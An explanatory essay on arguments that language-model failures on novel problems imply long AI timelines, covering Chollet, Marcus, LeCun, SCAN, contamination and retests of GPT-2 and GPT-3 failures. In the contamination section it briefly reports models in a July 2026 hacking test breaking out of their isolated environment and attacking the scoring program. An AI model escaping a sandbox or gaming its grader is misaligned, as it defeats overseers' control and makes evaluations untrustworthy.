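# Arguments for long AI timelines from failures on novel problems, and how they fared

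## The argument from failures to long timelines

Since about 2020, some researchers have argued that artificial general intelligence is still far away because language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, fail at problems unlike those in their training data. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means the ability to do or learn nearly any mental task a person can. A timeline is an estimate of when someone will build it, often given as a probability, such as even odds by 2040. Skeptics in this debate are people who doubt that making language models bigger leads to AGI. Few of them think it will never come, and they mainly disagree with others about how and when it will. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known skeptics, told James Manyika of Google in their *Learning Abstractions* (2026) that machines will at some point match people in every domain.

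Newer models have solved many of the problems that skeptics once cited. How much this weakens the argument depends on how its parts are connected.

### Language models, scaling and reasoning models

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behavior depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers train it on an enormous body of text, adjusting the parameters to raise the probability it gives to each token that actually came next. More precisely, training lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is that probability. To produce an answer, the software picks a token according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

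This first stage, pretraining, supplies most of a model's knowledge. In a second stage, people rate the model's answers, and developers adjust the parameters to favor highly rated answers. After that the parameters normally stay fixed, so the model does not keep learning from its users the way a new employee learns on the job. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (July 2026) calls the phrase "just predicting the next token" a skeptic's cliché. The article says that the phrase describes the mechanism correctly, and that models have had to build complex internal representations of language to predict as well as they do.

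Scaling means improving a model by giving it more parameters, data and computation without changing the basic method. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. By 2025 the largest training runs probably exceeded 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026. Prediction error falls along a smooth curve as parameters, data and computation grow together, and this regularity is the main reason to expect larger models to be more capable. But the curve describes average error over a large body of text, not which particular questions a model of a given size will answer correctly. A skeptic can therefore still argue that some questions will stay out of reach however low the average error falls.

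In late 2024 companies began to release reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1. These are language models given further training by trial and error. They attempt problems whose answers a program can check, such as code that must pass a test, and are rewarded when they succeed. The resulting models write out long working before they answer. The publication Transformer credits this kind of training with much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding. The change came fast. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, a later Transformer article by the International AI Safety Report's authors, describes reasoning models as a recent development with uncertain implications when the first report appeared in January 2025. People still dispute whether reasoning models count as a form of scaling.

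### Three skeptics and what they think is missing

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has criticized neural networks since the 1990s. He wrote in Fortune that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI (*The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus 2025). He thinks neural networks lack a grasp of abstract rules, and he proposes neurosymbolic systems, which join a neural network to explicit rules, programs or logic.

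LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, the many-layered neural networks behind today's AI, and now runs his own company, AMI Labs (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He thinks current systems lack both a world model, meaning an internal model that predicts the state of the world after a given action, and the ability to search through possible actions for a plan.

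François Chollet introduced the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to measure how well a system handles problems it has never seen, which he distinguishes from skill at familiar ones. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* describes his proposed solution, a system that assembles a small program for each new problem, using a neural network to suggest promising pieces.

### The four premises

The three differ a good deal over what intelligence is. Their case for a long wait can nevertheless be reduced to a common form:

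1. Language models fail at certain unfamiliar tasks that people manage.
2. The failures come from the kind of system a language model is, so more scale will not remove them.
3. General intelligence needs the ability that is missing.
4. Nobody has a replacement in hand, and finding one will take long.

If all four premises hold, general intelligence is a long way off. None of the skeptics stated the argument in quite this form, and they rely on different parts of it. Marcus, for example, ends *Breaking news* with a sentence that covers premises 2 and 3, writing that AGI needs approaches that generalize better beyond their training data. The sentence doesn't cover how long it will take to find them.

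An example about moving a table shows how much each premise has to establish. In August 2020, Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, gave GPT-3 the opening of a story to complete (Marcus and Davis 2020). The host of a small dinner party wants to serve dinner in the living room, but the dining table is wider than the doorway. GPT-3 wrote that the host would have to remove the door, and then had the host cut the door in half with a table saw and take off the top half, whereas most people would tip the table on its side.

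GPT-3 did fail here, though one reply to one wording doesn't give a failure rate. Premise 2 also requires a reason to think that the fault lies in the design. Marcus has had one since 1998, which he described to Leah Hoffmann in *'Not on the Best Path'*. He trained small neural networks to copy numbers, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks could then copy some even numbers they had not seen, but they failed on every odd number. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so the training had never required a 1 in the last place, and the networks had not learned the rule "copy whatever is there", which a child could apply at once. Marcus thinks that language models have the same weakness on a much larger scale, doing well close to their training data and breaking down far from it. If he is right, GPT-3 had not learned a concept of width that it could use to compare a table with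 a doorway, despite being trained on a lot of text about tables, doors and saws.

LeCun gives a different argument for premise 2. He told Manyika that developers can train a model on expert answers to common questions, but the number of possible questions is infinite, and a system that looked brilliant "suddenly looks totally stupid" on some version of a question it wasn't trained on. On this view, training a model to answer the dining-table question would not help it answer one about a piano and a staircase.

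GPT-3 may have given the sawn-door answer simply because it was too small or because its training data included too little about moving furniture. It also had to answer without working through the problem first. If any of these explains the failure, a later model of the same general kind should get the answer right, and the failure alone isn't enough to choose between these explanations and Marcus's diagnosis. Scott Alexander raised a related objection on the blog Astral Codex Ten. He took Marcus to be inferring from ridiculous mistakes that a specific skill, world-modeling, was missing and that someone would have to add it. Alexander replied that people don't have a tidy world model either, but messy habits of thought that approximate one when they work well. To illustrate this, he asked a five-year-old Marcus's questions. If he is right, a silly mistake may come from a poor approximation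 that more training would improve, rather than from a missing skill.

Premise 3 looks right in the case of the table, because someone who could not foresee whether one solid object will pass through another would struggle with many ordinary tasks. It is less certain in general because, as LeCun himself says, human intelligence is specialized too, or a $30 gadget could not beat people at chess. So a failure counts against a system only if general intelligence requires the ability behind it and cannot get that ability in some other way, such as by calling a separate program that handles the geometry. LeCun prefers examples chosen to meet this condition. Speaking in Seoul in October 2026, he granted that language models excel at programming and mathematics and pointed instead to driving, which a teenager learns in hours of practice while fully self-driving cars still do not exist (IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*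 (2026)). Whether general intelligence includes driving depends on the definition, and someone who has in mind only the work a person can do at a computer may leave it out.

Premise 4 is needed to get from a criticism of language models to a claim about dates, and it has the least support. Marcus told Hoffmann that a better idea would come at some point, perhaps tomorrow and perhaps in a decade or more. He was admitting that he didn't know when, which doesn't imply a long timeline. LeCun says that "a few conceptual breakthroughs" are still needed, and recalls that ideas can take anywhere from five to thirty years to change an industry, as deep learning did. But by his own account, practically every speech recognizer on mobile phones used deep learning within eighteen months of the first papers showing that it improved speech recognition. The slow part was getting to a convincing demonstration,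 and outsiders can't tell how close the next one is.

Skeptics also expect delay because they think enthusiasm for language models diverts resources from the alternatives. Chollet once said that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", a remark that Afifi-Sabet (2026) reprinted in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. Marcus complained to Hoffmann that investors left no room for anything else. This was a fair description for some years, but it no longer is. Transformer reports that by July 2026, AMI Labs had raised over $1 billion, as had Ineffable Intelligence, which former DeepMind researcher David Silver founded to build systems that learn from experience without imitating human data. This funding doesn't guarantee a new idea, but it makes neglect of the alternatives a weak reason to expect a long search.

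Someone can also take premise 2 seriously without being confident of a long wait, since one missing idea could add two years or thirty. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, put the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at about 50%, according to the same article.

### What later evidence can reach

Suppose a newer model, given the dinner-party story, tips the table on its side. This removes one example supporting premise 1. It also weakens premise 2, but how much depends on why the model succeeded. If developers had only enlarged GPT-3, the success would be direct evidence against the claim that scale cannot remove the failure. If the training data contained the published question and its answer, which researchers call contamination, the success would show almost nothing. Correct answers to many new variants, with different furniture and obstacles, would be much stronger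 evidence than one correct answer to the original. None of these results would affect premises 3 and 4, because they would not show whether general intelligence needs spatial reasoning or how long it takes to invent a new kind of AI.

Chollet's puzzles show why it matters how models succeed on a test. Scaling up pretraining barely raised scores on the first ARC-AGI test. GPT-4.5 reached about 10%, The Decoder reports, while people consistently scored above 95%. Then a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 matched human performance. Chollet could fairly say that larger-scale pretraining had not produced this result, and he credited methods that let a model adapt while it works on a problem.

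That defense of premise 2 undermines premise 4. If reasoning models are a new method, then a new method appeared soon after the skeptics had said one was necessary, and premise 4 fails for whatever abilities it supplied. If they are more scaling, premise 2 fails for those same abilities. A skeptic can keep both premises only by moving to abilities that reasoning models still lack.

When one failure is fixed, skeptics can usually point to another. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report found in early 2026 that models which excel in complex settings still fail at counting objects and reasoning about physical space. Some version of premise 1 has been true of every model so far, and it will probably be true of the next. A new failure therefore adds little unless someone explains why this one, unlike the ones before it, is built into the system.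 Such explanations become harder to believe each time skeptics blame a failure on the design and it later goes away with more of the same training.

Researchers can also test premise 2 by looking inside existing models. Transformer describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained a small GPT-style model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The model's internal activity represented the board anyway, so next-token prediction can produce a world model of a sort. A later study was less encouraging, finding that a model that predicted turn-by-turn driving directions in New York almost perfectly had an internal map full of nonsensical routes. The two results count against any claim that predicting text can never yield a model of the world, but they leave open how accurate such a model becomes when the world is larger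 than an Othello board.

Refuting the argument completely would remove one reason to expect long timelines, but it would not show that general intelligence is near. Other reasons might remain, such as the cost of computation or slow progress in robotics. Even if premises 1 to 3 were all correct and language models were a dead end, the timeline would still be short if a working replacement appeared next year.

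## What makes a problem novel

The skeptics' case concerns problems far from a model's training data, so they need a way to identify those problems. Roughly, a problem is novel for a model if the model can't solve it by recalling or lightly adapting something in its training data. It is hard to say how much adaptation counts as light. Most sentences people type into a chatbot have never been written in exactly those words, yet almost every problem resembles an earlier one if described loosely enough. Chollet and Marcus have both tried to draw the line, and they put it in different places.

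### Chollet's levels of generalization

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines generalization as the ability to handle situations that differ from those met before, and distinguishes four degrees of it.

| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing uncertain, because the program covers every case in advance | A tic-tac-toe program that runs through every position |
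| Local | New cases of a familiar task, much like the training examples | Telling cats from dogs in new photographs |
| Broad | A wide family of related tasks, including situations its makers did not foresee | A robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones | People |

In 2019 Chollet thought that machine learning had reached local generalization, but that even the most advanced systems arguably fell short of broad generalization. He uses "general intelligence" to mean extreme generalization, limited to the range of tasks that people face.

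Chollet also points out that a situation may be new to a program but familiar to its programmer, who has built in the answer. In the 1960s a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests, but its author, Evans, had worked out the abstract form of the puzzles beforehand. Chollet thinks that in such cases the developer has solved the test. He therefore wants tests whose tasks are unknown to both the system and its developers, and he calls success on them developer-aware generalization.

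The same worry leads him to separate skill from intelligence. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, so the skill is good evidence of an ability to learn. A chess program may owe the same skill to rules that programmers wrote or to an enormous number of practice games. With unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited training data, developers can "buy" as much skill as they like. Chollet defines intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. His full formula averages over many tasks and over the different courses that training might take. In simplified form, each task contributes

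(skill × difficulty of generalization) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Skill is the average score on the task after training. The difficulty of generalization runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much someone would have to add to the simplest program that fits the training examples to make it pass the test. If that program passes unchanged, the difficulty is zero. Chollet illustrates this with points on a line. In training, −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true", so the simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero". That rule fails on the test point −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

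Prior knowledge is the share of the solution that the system has before it starts the task. Experience is the new, relevant information it takes in while learning. If two systems reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks, but one needed four times as much prior knowledge and experience combined, that one gets a quarter of the credit. Nobody can calculate these figures exactly, because they depend on the length of the shortest program that does a given job, which no general procedure can find. The formula is more useful as a guide to designing tests.

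By this definition, a language model could answer expert questions in a thousand fields and still have low intelligence, because it needed trillions of words of training. No exam score alone could therefore prove Chollet wrong, but this also makes his definition less relevant to timelines. A company that wants its accounts done cares much more about whether the software can do them than about how many accounts it saw in training. Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when the task is fixed in advance. His definition matters for work that keeps presenting situations nobody planned for, and it is unclear how much human work is like that.

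A more recent version of his puzzle tests, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), replaces the formula with a count of the moves a system needs to solve an unfamiliar environment on first contact, compared with the number people need. Anyone can apply this measure, but it leaves out whatever the system learned before the test began, which was half of the original complaint. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises another objection, that the approach ties intelligence so closely to one class of abstract puzzle that the test may measure aptitude for those puzzles. This objection applies more to the tests than to the 2019 definition, which covers whatever range of tasks one chooses.

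### Marcus's training space

Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, distinguished more precisely between inputs inside and outside the training space. He treats each input as a list of features with values, such as a digit that is 0 or 1. An input is inside the space if each feature's value occurred somewhere in training, even if the combination is new, and outside if any value never occurred. He argued that the standard networks of the time could often generalize inside this space but could not extend certain rules, such as copying, beyond it. Such rules apply to every input and give a different output for each.

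In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2003) works through a simple four-digit version of his experiment with even and odd numbers. The network has an input node and an output node for each digit, with a layer of nodes in between. It learns to copy the even binary numbers 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000. When it is then given 1111, it generally answers 1110, whereas people given the same examples answer 1111.

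The reason lies in the arithmetic of backpropagation, the standard way to train a network. After each example, it changes every connection by

learning rate × error signal × activity of the sending node

Training changes each connection by the product of the learning rate, which is a small constant, the sending node's activity, and an error signal that reflects how far the receiving node was from its correct activity. All four training numbers end in 0, so the last input node's activity is always 0 and its connections keep their random starting values. The correct activity for the last output node is also 0 every time, so training adjusts the connections leading into it until it reliably gives 0. The other three output nodes learn to copy, but this doesn't help the last one, because the error signal for its connections depends only on its own error. So when the input is 1111, the last output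 digit is still 0.

Marcus's point was that people make a different inference, not that this answer is illogical. A learner that goes by frequencies should expect another 0. But people told that W X H becomes H X W and that H K X becomes X K H turn S O C into C O S, without having seen any of those letters reversed. More training of the same kind doesn't help the network. If it were trained in this way on "a rose is a rose" and 998 similar sentences, it would still fail on the thousandth word. Practice on a different task didn't help either. When Marcus taught a network to copy all ten-digit binary numbers, both odd and even, and then to reverse the digits using only even numbers, it could not reverse the odd ones.

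Some designs avoid this problem. A network can represent the whole number as the activity of one node, joined to one output node by a connection of strength 1, and it will copy 15 as easily as 14. Or it can pass the digits one at a time through the same small network, so that what it learns about the first digit also applies to the last. Other designs represent variables explicitly. Marcus thought these designs supported his argument. In his view they were rule-following programs built out of nodes, and he had only denied that networks could do without rules.

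Today's language models are mostly transformers, which use the same connections at every position in a text. A digit in fourth place therefore passes through connections that training has adjusted on digits in every other place, which is close to the one-at-a-time escape. A token absent from the training data would still have untrained connections of its own, but a model can usually spell out a new word from smaller pieces it knows. So the 1998 argument does not show that a language model must fail to learn a general rule. Marcus could answer that shared connections are themselves part of what it takes to follow rules. That would preserve his theory of what rules require, but he would then need another reason to expect language models to lack rules.

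### New combinations of familiar words

In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced a benchmark called SCAN, a miniature language in which each of 20,910 commands translates into a sequence of actions. "Jump left", for example, becomes LTURN JUMP. They trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, on some of the commands and tested them on others. All the test commands were new to the networks, but the scores depended greatly on how those commands differed from the ones used in training.

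When Lake and Baroni held back a random fifth of the commands for testing, the best network got 99.8% of them right. When they trained on commands that needed at most 22 actions and tested on those that needed 24 to 48, the best score was 20.8%. In the hardest version, the networks saw "walk", "run" and "look" in all kinds of commands but "jump" only on its own. They then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice", and the best score was 1.2%. With "turn left" in place of "jump", the best score was 90.3%. Lake and Baroni's explanation is that commands such as "walk left" also involve turning left, so the networks had seen that action in use.

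*Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply, disputes that SCAN necessarily tests strong generalization. Lake and Baroni had acknowledged that a network might have no evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. To test this, they added some longer "jump" commands to the training data. The score rose to 38.3% with eight of these commands and to 88.4% with 32. The networks could learn to use the new verb, but gradually, whereas a person who had grasped the rule would need one example. Some of the networks' mistakes were also hard to reconcile with having learned the rule. One network correctly handled "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

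Language models later did much better. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) reports that a version of GPT-3 scored 16.7% on one of the harder divisions of SCAN with an ordinary prompt and 99.7% with newer prompting methods. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes one of these methods, in which the model is given a handful of examples, breaks a command into simpler ones, and solves them in order, using the earlier answers in the later ones. The method needed no further training and also worked for the longer action sequences. SCAN is therefore no longer an example of something language models can't do, but this was not quite the same test that the recurrent networks failed. GPT-3's training data contained the word "jump" in many sentences, and people had supplied the strategy of breaking up the command, so in Chollet's terms the task was not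 new to the developers.

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) changed the training instead of the prompt. They trained a standard transformer on many small tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar. Because the rules kept changing, only skill at combining words carried over from one task to the next. They gave the network and 25 people the same 14 examples in an invented language and asked them to carry out ten new instructions. The network followed the rules 82.4% of the time and the people 80.7%. On SCAN's tests with new words, including "jump", a network trained in a similar way made errors less than 1% of the time.

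This is strong evidence against the claim that neural networks inherently cannot apply a rule to a new word. It is weaker evidence about language models, because Lake and Baroni designed the training to produce this ability, and training on ordinary text might not. The SCAN result also covered only new words and new combinations of words, not new sentence structures.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

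People often summarize the skeptics' view as the claim that language models merely interpolate, or fill in the gaps between their training examples. Interpolation has an exact geometric definition, which treats each example as a point in space. The convex hull of the examples is the smallest region without dents that contains them all, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. Handling a new point is interpolation if the point lies inside the hull and extrapolation if it lies outside.

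On this definition, interpolation almost never happens. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, start from a theorem about points scattered evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions. When *d* is large, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull of the existing points only if there are more than about 2^(*d*/2)/*d* of them. For 100 dimensions this is about 11 trillion points, and even a small color photograph has thousands of dimensions, one for each number that describes it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) offers the intuition that in many dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume lies close to its boundary. A new point can therefore be more extreme than any earlier one in a great many directions.

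Real images behave the same way. Balestriero and his coauthors examined the numbers that a trained network uses internally to describe photographs. With ten of these numbers, 90% of the test images lay inside the hull of a million training images. With 30, only 1% did. Networks classify such images very well, so geometric extrapolation is routine and doesn't predict failure. LeCun, himself a skeptic, thus helped discredit one of the simplest versions of the skeptics' argument.

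The result does not affect Marcus's argument, because his training space is a different region from the convex hull of the training data. Four-digit binary numbers are the corners of a four-dimensional cube, and no corner of a cube lies inside the convex hull of the others. A network that copies 0110 after training only on other even numbers is therefore extrapolating in the geometric sense, although for Marcus it is still inside the training space. The claim that language models only interpolate is false in the geometric sense, and anyone who means it in another sense needs to define that sense. Skeptics have to say how the new problem differs from the training data, as Lake and Baroni did with longer sequences and with a verb that appeared in training only on its own. They also have to say so before seeing the model's answer, since otherwise they could call any problem novel once the model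 gets it wrong.

### Four practical tests, and how contamination gets in

Language models train on too much text for anyone to compare a question with all of it, and companies rarely let outsiders try. Researchers instead make problems novel by keeping them secret, writing them after the model's training data ends, altering familiar questions, or posing problems that nobody has solved.

All four are meant to guard against contamination, which can raise scores greatly. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, cite a 13-billion-parameter model that matched GPT-4 after training on reworded test questions. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), the effect grows with model size because larger models memorize more. In the dispute over timelines, contamination mostly helps the skeptics, since it gives reason to discount only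 a model's successes.

Keeping a test secret prevents only the most direct kind of contamination, in which the questions themselves enter the training data. Angulo and her coauthors give the example of a private test in clinical genomics whose questions come from published case reports. A model trained on the reports can recall the answers even if the test was not in its training data. Questions behind restricted access can also reach a new model through scraped data, or through training on the output of another model that has been exposed to them.

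Questions written after training can't have leaked in this way, and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) mentions tests that use newly released competition problems for this reason. But a new problem may follow an old pattern, and solving it then takes only what Chollet calls local generalization. A new question can also have an old answer. For example, someone may write a question today about which gene causes a disease, giving only the evidence available ten years ago. If researchers identified the gene before the model's training ended, the model can simply remember it. Questions also don't stay new for long, because the next model may train on them.

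Altered questions keep the problem but change the names or numbers, or add an irrelevant clause, so that a memorized answer no longer fits. If the score drops by more than chance would explain, the model was probably relying on the familiar form. Angulo and her coauthors want testers to choose the alterations in advance and report scores on both versions, and they treat a drop as evidence but not proof. A steady score doesn't rule out contamination, because a model may benefit from it even when the wording no longer matches. *Beyond the Black Box* describes experiments in which training on distorted copies of test questions raised scores almost as much as training on clean data.

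A model that can use tools may also find the answers during the test, even if they weren't in its training data. In programming tests, a project's version history sometimes includes the fix the model has to write, and a model with web access may find the questions and answers online. Cutting off internet access usually prevents the second problem, but it failed in July 2026, when models taking a test of hacking ability broke out of their isolated environment and into outside systems. OpenAI, which ran the test, first said the models had reached the answers, but an independent investigation found that the attack was aimed at the scoring program. Angulo and her coauthors conclude that someone has to check each test run separately, because no benchmark can be permanently certified against this problem.

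Unsolved problems, most of them in mathematics, are the least vulnerable to contamination, because there is no known answer to memorize or look up. The main risk is that an obscure paper already contains the solution, or most of it, unnoticed. A model's success on such a problem is hard to explain as recall. Failures are much less informative, because human experts have failed at the same problems.

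## Handpicked failures of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and their fate

In January 2020 Marcus tested GPT-2 on everyday situations he had made up. The wording was new to the model, but a child could have handled most of them. That August he and Ernest Davis published a second list, for GPT-3, which included a problem about getting a dining table through a doorway. Later models got nearly everything on both lists right. In June 2022 Marcus and Scott Alexander argued publicly about whether this counted against Marcus's diagnosis of the failures.

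### The lists of 2020

GPT-2 continued whatever text a user typed, so Marcus wrote openings that a person would know how to finish. The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* prints them with the model's continuations. Given two trophies on a table and then one more, GPT-2 put the total at "five trophies". For four plates with one cookie on each, it gave "24, 5 as a topping and 2 as the filling". It correctly gave Greek as the fluent language of someone who grew up in Athens, but gave Creole for someone from Mykonos. Its answers also varied between trials. For a man from Delphi, which the prompt placed in Greece, it gave Greek, then Latin, then "Coptic Arabic".

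Marcus treated GPT-2 as a test of an old philosophical question. John Locke is associated with the view that people learn almost everything from experience, while Noam Chomsky and Marcus think that people are born with some of the structure they need for language, objects, space and time. GPT-2 had almost none of this structure built in and had trained on 40 gigabytes of text. Marcus called it "a monumental experiment in Locke's hypothesis, and so far it has failed", and thought it was time to consider investing in different approaches. But the failures of one network of one size can't show how a larger one would perform.

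GPT-3, with over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, came out a few months later. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in MIT Technology Review, Marcus and Davis printed six of its failures in full. In one, you absentmindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice, can't smell anything because of a cold, and drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis thought it wrote this because similar words often follow passages about someone drinking something they can't smell. In their view, GPT-3 had learned "correlations between words, and nothing more", and had drawn no conclusion about whether the mixture was safe. They found the same weaknesses as in GPT-2 and wrote that a hundred times more data had helped "only a bit".

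The six failures came from a set of 157 tests. Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague of Marcus and Davis, ran the tests because OpenAI had not given the pair access to GPT-3. Marcus and Davis (2020) published the full set in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, and judged 71 tests successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed. They called these totals "essentially meaningless" because they had written the questions to be hard and had dropped any that a game running on a version of GPT-3 answered sensibly. They also asked other researchers not to use the set to measure progress.

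### Alexander's retest

To support his bet that larger image generators would soon stop making silly mistakes, Alexander tested a newer version of GPT-3 on nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed and the six published failures of the original GPT-3, keeping Marcus's wording. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* reports that the newer version scored between five and seven out of nine on the GPT-2 prompts, depending on how strictly one marks, and four and a half out of six on the GPT-3 prompts.

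The doubtful cases were partly due to the wording of the prompts. Given a prompt about someone who grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, the model still wrote that they spoke "fluent Spanish", but Alexander pointed out that Americans don't tell one another, in English, that they are fluent in English. When he changed the prompt to ask for the person's most likely first language, the model answered English. In another prompt, someone left their keys in a pub and went home, and the model wrote that the keys were "now in my purse". When asked a plain question about a similar story set in a bar, the model answered correctly on the second rewording.

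Alexander also had to rule out the possibility that OpenAI had added Marcus's published examples to the training data. He reports testing a similar question of his own for each of the nine GPT-2 items and finding no sign of this. He didn't publish these questions or count the results, so readers have to take his word for it.

Marcus and Davis responded by rerunning the whole set, with duplicates removed, on the newer GPT-3. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) reports 40 successes in 80 tests, or 50%, compared with 45% in 2020. The rerun included the six examples that Alexander had used, one of them slightly reworded.

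| Situation | GPT-3, August 2020 | Alexander's run, June 2022 | Davis and Marcus's run, June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grape juice gets into your cranberry juice | "You are now dead." | You take a sip to check the taste (right) | It won't taste great but will probably be fine (flawed) |
| The dining table is wider than the doorway | You saw the door in half | You take the legs off the table (right) | You turn the table sideways (right) |
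| A lawyer with stained suit pants decides to wear a bathing suit to court | A bailiff shows the lawyer to the courtroom | Normally inappropriate, but the lawyer could explain (half right) | The court may allow it in hot weather (wrong) |
| Penny says not to buy Jack a top, because he has one | "He will get a top." | "He will like a bottom." (wrong) | "He will make you buy him a top." (wrong) |
| You left your clothes at the dry cleaner's. Where are they? | "I have a lot of clothes." | At the dry cleaner's (right) | At the dry cleaner's (right) |
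| You stir lemonade with a cigarette | It keeps falling on the floor, and someone founds a cremation association | The ash makes the drink bitter (right) | Ash gets into the drink (right) |

Davis and Marcus objected that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could find improvement but not deterioration. Some answers had got worse. When six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020, but the newer version answered five.

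Their complaint is stronger than the frog example suggests, because the original GPT-3 did not always fail the six printed examples either. In 2020 Summers-Stay had run most questions at two settings, one where the software always chose the most probable next token and one where it chose with some randomness. He tried five of the six examples at both, and GPT-3 passed two of the five at the setting that the magazine did not print. At the more random setting, it had the host take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. So if Alexander had rerun the printed examples on the original GPT-3, it would probably have passed some of them.

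The rerun had so few tests that the rise from 45% to 50% could easily be chance. Even if every test is treated as independent, the figures are compatible with anything from a drop of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 18. The marking was also harsh on long answers. In one story, Tessa wants a dog and meets a friend who is giving one away because Katie is allergic to it. In 2020 GPT-3 never had Tessa ask for the dog, and Marcus and Davis marked both its answers "flawed". Its 2022 answer, which they marked a failure, had her adopt the dog, as they thought she should, but added that the dog and Katie had been best friends ever since.

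Davis and Marcus themselves noticed that the newer model gave far fewer bizarre answers and strayed less from the subject. Their pass rate doesn't reflect this improvement, because they counted a suggestion to eat soup with a fork and a sudden digression about cremation as one failure each.

### Examples and the missing model of the world

Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, granted that some of his examples no longer worked and that a correct answer to any given question had become more likely. He denied that this affected the underlying problem, "a lack of cognitive models of the world". He said his claim had been about kinds of reasoning, such as physical, social and biological, which his examples only illustrated. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find lots of failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access. He also reported a new failure from Davis, who had asked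 GPT-3 when Sally's cow, which died yesterday, would be alive again. Davis added "Let's think step by step" to the question, a popular trick at the time, and GPT-3 reasoned that the answer was nine months from now, the time it takes for a new cow to be born.

Alexander declined the bet because he expected Marcus to win it. He had never claimed that the next model would make no mistakes. In his reply on Astral Codex Ten, he asked why the improvement should stop short of human ability. He estimated, in what he called an irresponsible guess, that the human brain has a hundred trillion parameters, about 100,000 times as many as GPT-2 and 1,000 times as many as GPT-3. If the smaller network reasons badly and the larger one noticeably better, their results hardly show that a brain-sized network would fail. He added that Marcus could not name any kind of reasoning problem that such models would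 never solve. Alexander put the chance that scaling works this way at close to even.

Marcus is right that correct answers don't prove that a system has a model of the world. Alexander had already conceded this, noting that someone could fix the habit of ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, of replying "Hello" in the middle of a conversation without making it intelligent. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more*, the psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that each new GPT would avoid the last one's mistakes, but similarly held that even if it did, this would not show that it was approaching AGI.

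But Marcus can't treat the failures as evidence and the successes as irrelevant. If a completion in which the drinker dies of grape juice makes it more likely that GPT-3 has no model of the world, then one in which the drinker survives must make that less likely, at least a little. He could argue that successes are weaker evidence than failures, because word patterns alone may produce the right answer, whereas a system with a model of the world would never make such mistakes. That second claim needs support, and human errors count against it. Marcus answered Alexander again that month in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* His answer to the title question was "Probably so", a more modest claim than people often took his lists to support.

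### Hofstadter's nonsense questions

Also in June 2022, Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, published *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* in The Economist. He called the achievements of artificial neural networks astonishing, but thought GPT-3's answers to his nonsensical questions showed how little lay behind them. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, GPT-3 replied that it happened in October 2016.

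GPT-3's answers depended on its instructions. In slides published by the National Academies, it answered "Nonsense" to the same bridge question after a prompt said that the bot replies "Nonsense" to questions that are nonsense. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports similar success with the phrase "yo be real". In the text GPT-3 had learned from, people seldom ask when something happened unless it did happen, so a confident date was a reasonable continuation even though it was a bad answer.

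Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was only separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. If so, it would also answer "yo be real" to sensible questions on odd subjects. A test of whether a model recognizes nonsense therefore needs to include strange but meaningful questions as well. Still, the retests show that Hofstadter's original result partly reflected how GPT-3 interpreted its task.

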